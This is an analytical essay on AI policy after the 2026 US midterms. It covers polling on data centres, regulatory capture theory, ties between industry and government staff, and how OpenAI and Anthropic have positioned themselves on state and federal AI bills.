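The exit polls seem to contradict one another. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports an NBC News poll in which 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. Other accounts describe the question as covering AI as well. But *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 per cent. It also reports his finding that voters placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies as industries for Democrats to crack down on.

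The figures probably differ because they come from different questions. A voter can consider five issues major and still name the cost of living when asked for the one that mattered most. The NBC poll measures how many people care about AI at all, and Buchanan's figure suggests how few would change their vote because of it. A politician could reasonably conclude that supporting regulation is popular, but that they could neglect it without losing office.

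Democrats won large majorities, at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), researchers who surveyed 1,000 adults in August report that opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democrats, even after allowing for party, ideology and demographics. This is an association, and voters had other reasons to support Democrats. The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes that the president's party usually loses seats in midterms and that voters were angry about prices and the war in Iran.

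The new majorities can hold hearings and demand documents, which would make Congress less dependent on what developers choose to disclose. But they cannot pass laws alone. Ending debate in the Senate would take four Republican votes if every Democrat agreed, and overriding a veto by President Trump would take 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists many proposals, including the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. The firm considers the scope and timing of any new laws uncertain.

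### What counts as regulatory capture

*The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), by the economist George Stigler, is the classic account of how industries influence their regulators. It argues that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A state can offer an industry subsidies, fixed prices, limits on substitute products and barriers against new competitors. Each company gains a lot from these favours, so the industry has strong reasons to seek them, while each consumer loses too little to organise against them. One of Stigler's examples was the truck weight limits that states set in the 1930s, which protected railways. States tended to set looser limits where farmers owned many trucks and where railways carried freight too far for trucks to compete.

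*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, argues that people have become too quick to diagnose capture whenever they dislike a rule. It defines capture as a result or process in which regulation repeatedly serves the regulated industry instead of the public interest, because of the industry's own intent and action. To show capture, a critic therefore has to say what the public interest required, and show that policy moved away from it towards the industry and that the industry intended this and helped cause it. The book also distinguishes strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which reduces the benefits of a rule that is still worth having.

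Parts of California's SB 53 fit the second description. Companies and trade groups lobbied, and legislators removed the audits and cut the maximum fine by 90 percent. But to call this capture, a critic would still have to show that the audits were worth their cost and that lobbying, more than the governor's own doubts, caused the changes. Even then the capture would be weak, because the law made companies disclose more than they had to before.

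Capture can also work through what officials believe, without a bribe or even a donation. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how the industry influences the American government. The experts worried mainly that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation or rules that put some goals too far ahead of others. They most often described these channels:

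| Channel | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing information | 9 |
| Officials' regard for the industry's status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The interviews show which channels informed people notice, but not how much each one changes policy. Wei and colleagues also interviewed only seventeen people, and did so before Leading the Future existed. Still, agenda-setting is plausibly a prominent channel. If a company persuades officials that the main danger is losing to China, it may not need to lobby against a safety rule, because officials will already see the rule as a handicap.

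### A small circle of people

The same people move among AI companies, foundations, think tanks and governments, as Jade Leung's career shows. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, helped found Open Philanthropy, which funded policy fellowships. Carson runs both Public First and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The Trump administration also has ties to industry. David Sacks was a venture capitalist before he advised Trump on AI, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, came from Scale AI, a company that sells training data to developers.

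Some movement of staff between AI companies and government is hard to avoid, since few people understand frontier models and most of them have worked for a developer at some point. Former employees may also be more willing to doubt a company's claims, because they know how it runs its tests. But someone who hopes to return to a company may avoid offending a future employer, and the people who move between the two may share assumptions that no outsider gets to challenge. Public records can show who moved where, but they seldom show whether the move changed anyone's advice.

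When people with such ties support measures that developers dislike, that is some evidence of their independence. The sponsors of SB 1047 did so, although they had to accept changes that Anthropic wanted.

### When companies ask for rules

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024. On 9 September 2026 it called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. On the same day, American time, it sent the email about the Medicare breach, which it had known of for about a month. The delay shows why a legislator should not rely on the company's goodwill until such rules are in place. It doesn't prove that the call was insincere, because a company can want a reporting law and still handle its own report badly.

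A developer might ask for regulation for several reasons. Its staff may fear an accident, at their own company or a rival's, and a law would bind every company without the antitrust problem that voluntary agreements raise. It may also want one weak national law to replace stricter state laws, or rules that burden its competitors more than itself. For example, a hypothetical audit that costs $5 million would take 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $5 billion, but 10 per cent of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. The high revenue thresholds in recent bills reduce this concern, since they would exempt most small companies from the costly duties.

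These motives can coexist. DuPont had both scientific and commercial reasons to accept limits on CFCs, and the resulting treaty was still good for the public. So a company's sincerity matters less than what the law or treaty it supports would do.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both backed two Californian bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certification was voluntary, and certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries or damage. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules on their independence. Good auditors would be valuable, particularly if other laws required developers to hire them. But in those versions, AB 1405 mainly burdened auditors, and SB 813 offered developers legal protection in return for checks. The companies'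 support for the bills is therefore weak evidence of whether either would accept a rule that could stop a release.

A company's support for regulation is better evidence of concern when it backs a specific bill that would burden it more than its rivals, and keeps backing the bill after legislators make it stricter. Anthropic's record is mixed by this standard. It supported SB 53 while the trade groups opposed it, and it gives money to a network that wants states to keep their powers. But it came to favor SB 1047 only after Wiener had weakened the bill. OpenAI's record is harder to interpret, because its president financed the campaign against Bores while the company asked for national rules. According to Mills, Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, thinks some AI leaders say they want regulation but hope it won't go very far.

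### Laws the industry did not want

Governments have acted against the wishes of much of the industry several times. California enacted SB 53 over trade groups' opposition, the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws that many technology companies wanted, and the EU kept binding duties that Mistral had lobbied against. In the American safety laws, though, companies had more success against specific provisions, such as California's audits and New York's ban on unsafe releases. This pattern may partly reflect the governors' own preferences, and three states are too few to establish a rule. Still, passing a law against the companies' wishes will probably be easier than keeping its strictest clauses.

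Voters have concerns about AI that the companies did not create and have been unable to remove. Gold reports that, in a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if those rules slowed development. By the election, two thirds of voters in an NBC poll said AI would do society more harm than good. Brad Carson and Scott Wiener can use that opinion, and so can candidates who take no money from either network.

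On election day, opponents of development also won 40 of 41 local ballot contests over data centres. Local voters could decide what to allow on nearby land without a model evaluation, an incident report or a donation from Anthropic. Their reasons had more to do with local effects than with dangerous models. In the August survey, 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment and 10 per cent mentioned utility bills, while 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. The votes may make computing power slower or more expensive to build, but a company that loses one site can look for another, and the ballot measures don't regulate how it tests the models it trains there.
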